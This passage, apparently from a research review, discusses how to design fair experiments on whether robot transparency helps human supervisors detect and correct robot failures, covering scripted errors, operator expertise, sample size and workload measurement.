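A fair test would give people the same robot with and without transparency, and have it fail rarely. The researchers would need to decide in advance how each attempt would end if nobody intervened, as Wang and colleagues did. They could then classify each intervention as needed or unneeded and report h and f separately. A rise in d′ alone would not be enough, since the 2024 study found one without a significant change in h.

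The robot itself has to make the errors, or the test would be open to the same objection as the nuclear simulator study. Some errors should be obvious and others look like normal work. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping, while experts stepped in when they detected inefficiency or failure. A test with only obvious failures could make novices seem better supervisors than they are. Researchers should test trained supervisors if the robot will have them.

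Experiments also need to include trials in which the robot's display is wrong. A robot that mistakes a blue part for a red one will probably show a red part on its screen and give a sensible reason for putting it in the red bin. If researchers script a failure in the robot's movement but leave its display accurate, the display will look more useful than it would be in practice.

Monitoring habits take time to form, so researchers could track how often people look at the robot and wait until that rate levels off before introducing a failure. The first failure is especially informative because people may become more alert after seeing one. A later failure, after another long run without errors, would show whether that alertness had lasted.

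Such a test would have to be large. If each person encounters one failure, and transparency raises the share who catch it from 70% to 90%, researchers would need about 62 people per version of the robot for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the robot fails once in 100 actions, those people would have to supervise thousands of actions in total. This may be why most experiments use robots that fail so often.

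Participants should also have a second task, since complacency typically appears when people have to divide their attention. Performance on that task would also show how workload changes from moment to moment. Wright and colleagues gave participants the NASA-TLX questionnaire only after all three missions, so the scores combine routine work with the moments when RoboLeader was wrong. In the 2024 study, people rated their workload after every mission, which would let researchers compare missions with good advice to missions with bad advice.

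Low reported workload during a robot failure may mean that the person missed it. Someone who notices the failure has to work out what is wrong, stop the robot and fix the problem, so their workload should rise. Researchers should therefore compare workload among people who noticed the failure. They should also check whether those people's corrections worked, because a supervisor who is out of practice may notice the problem in time and still make it worse.
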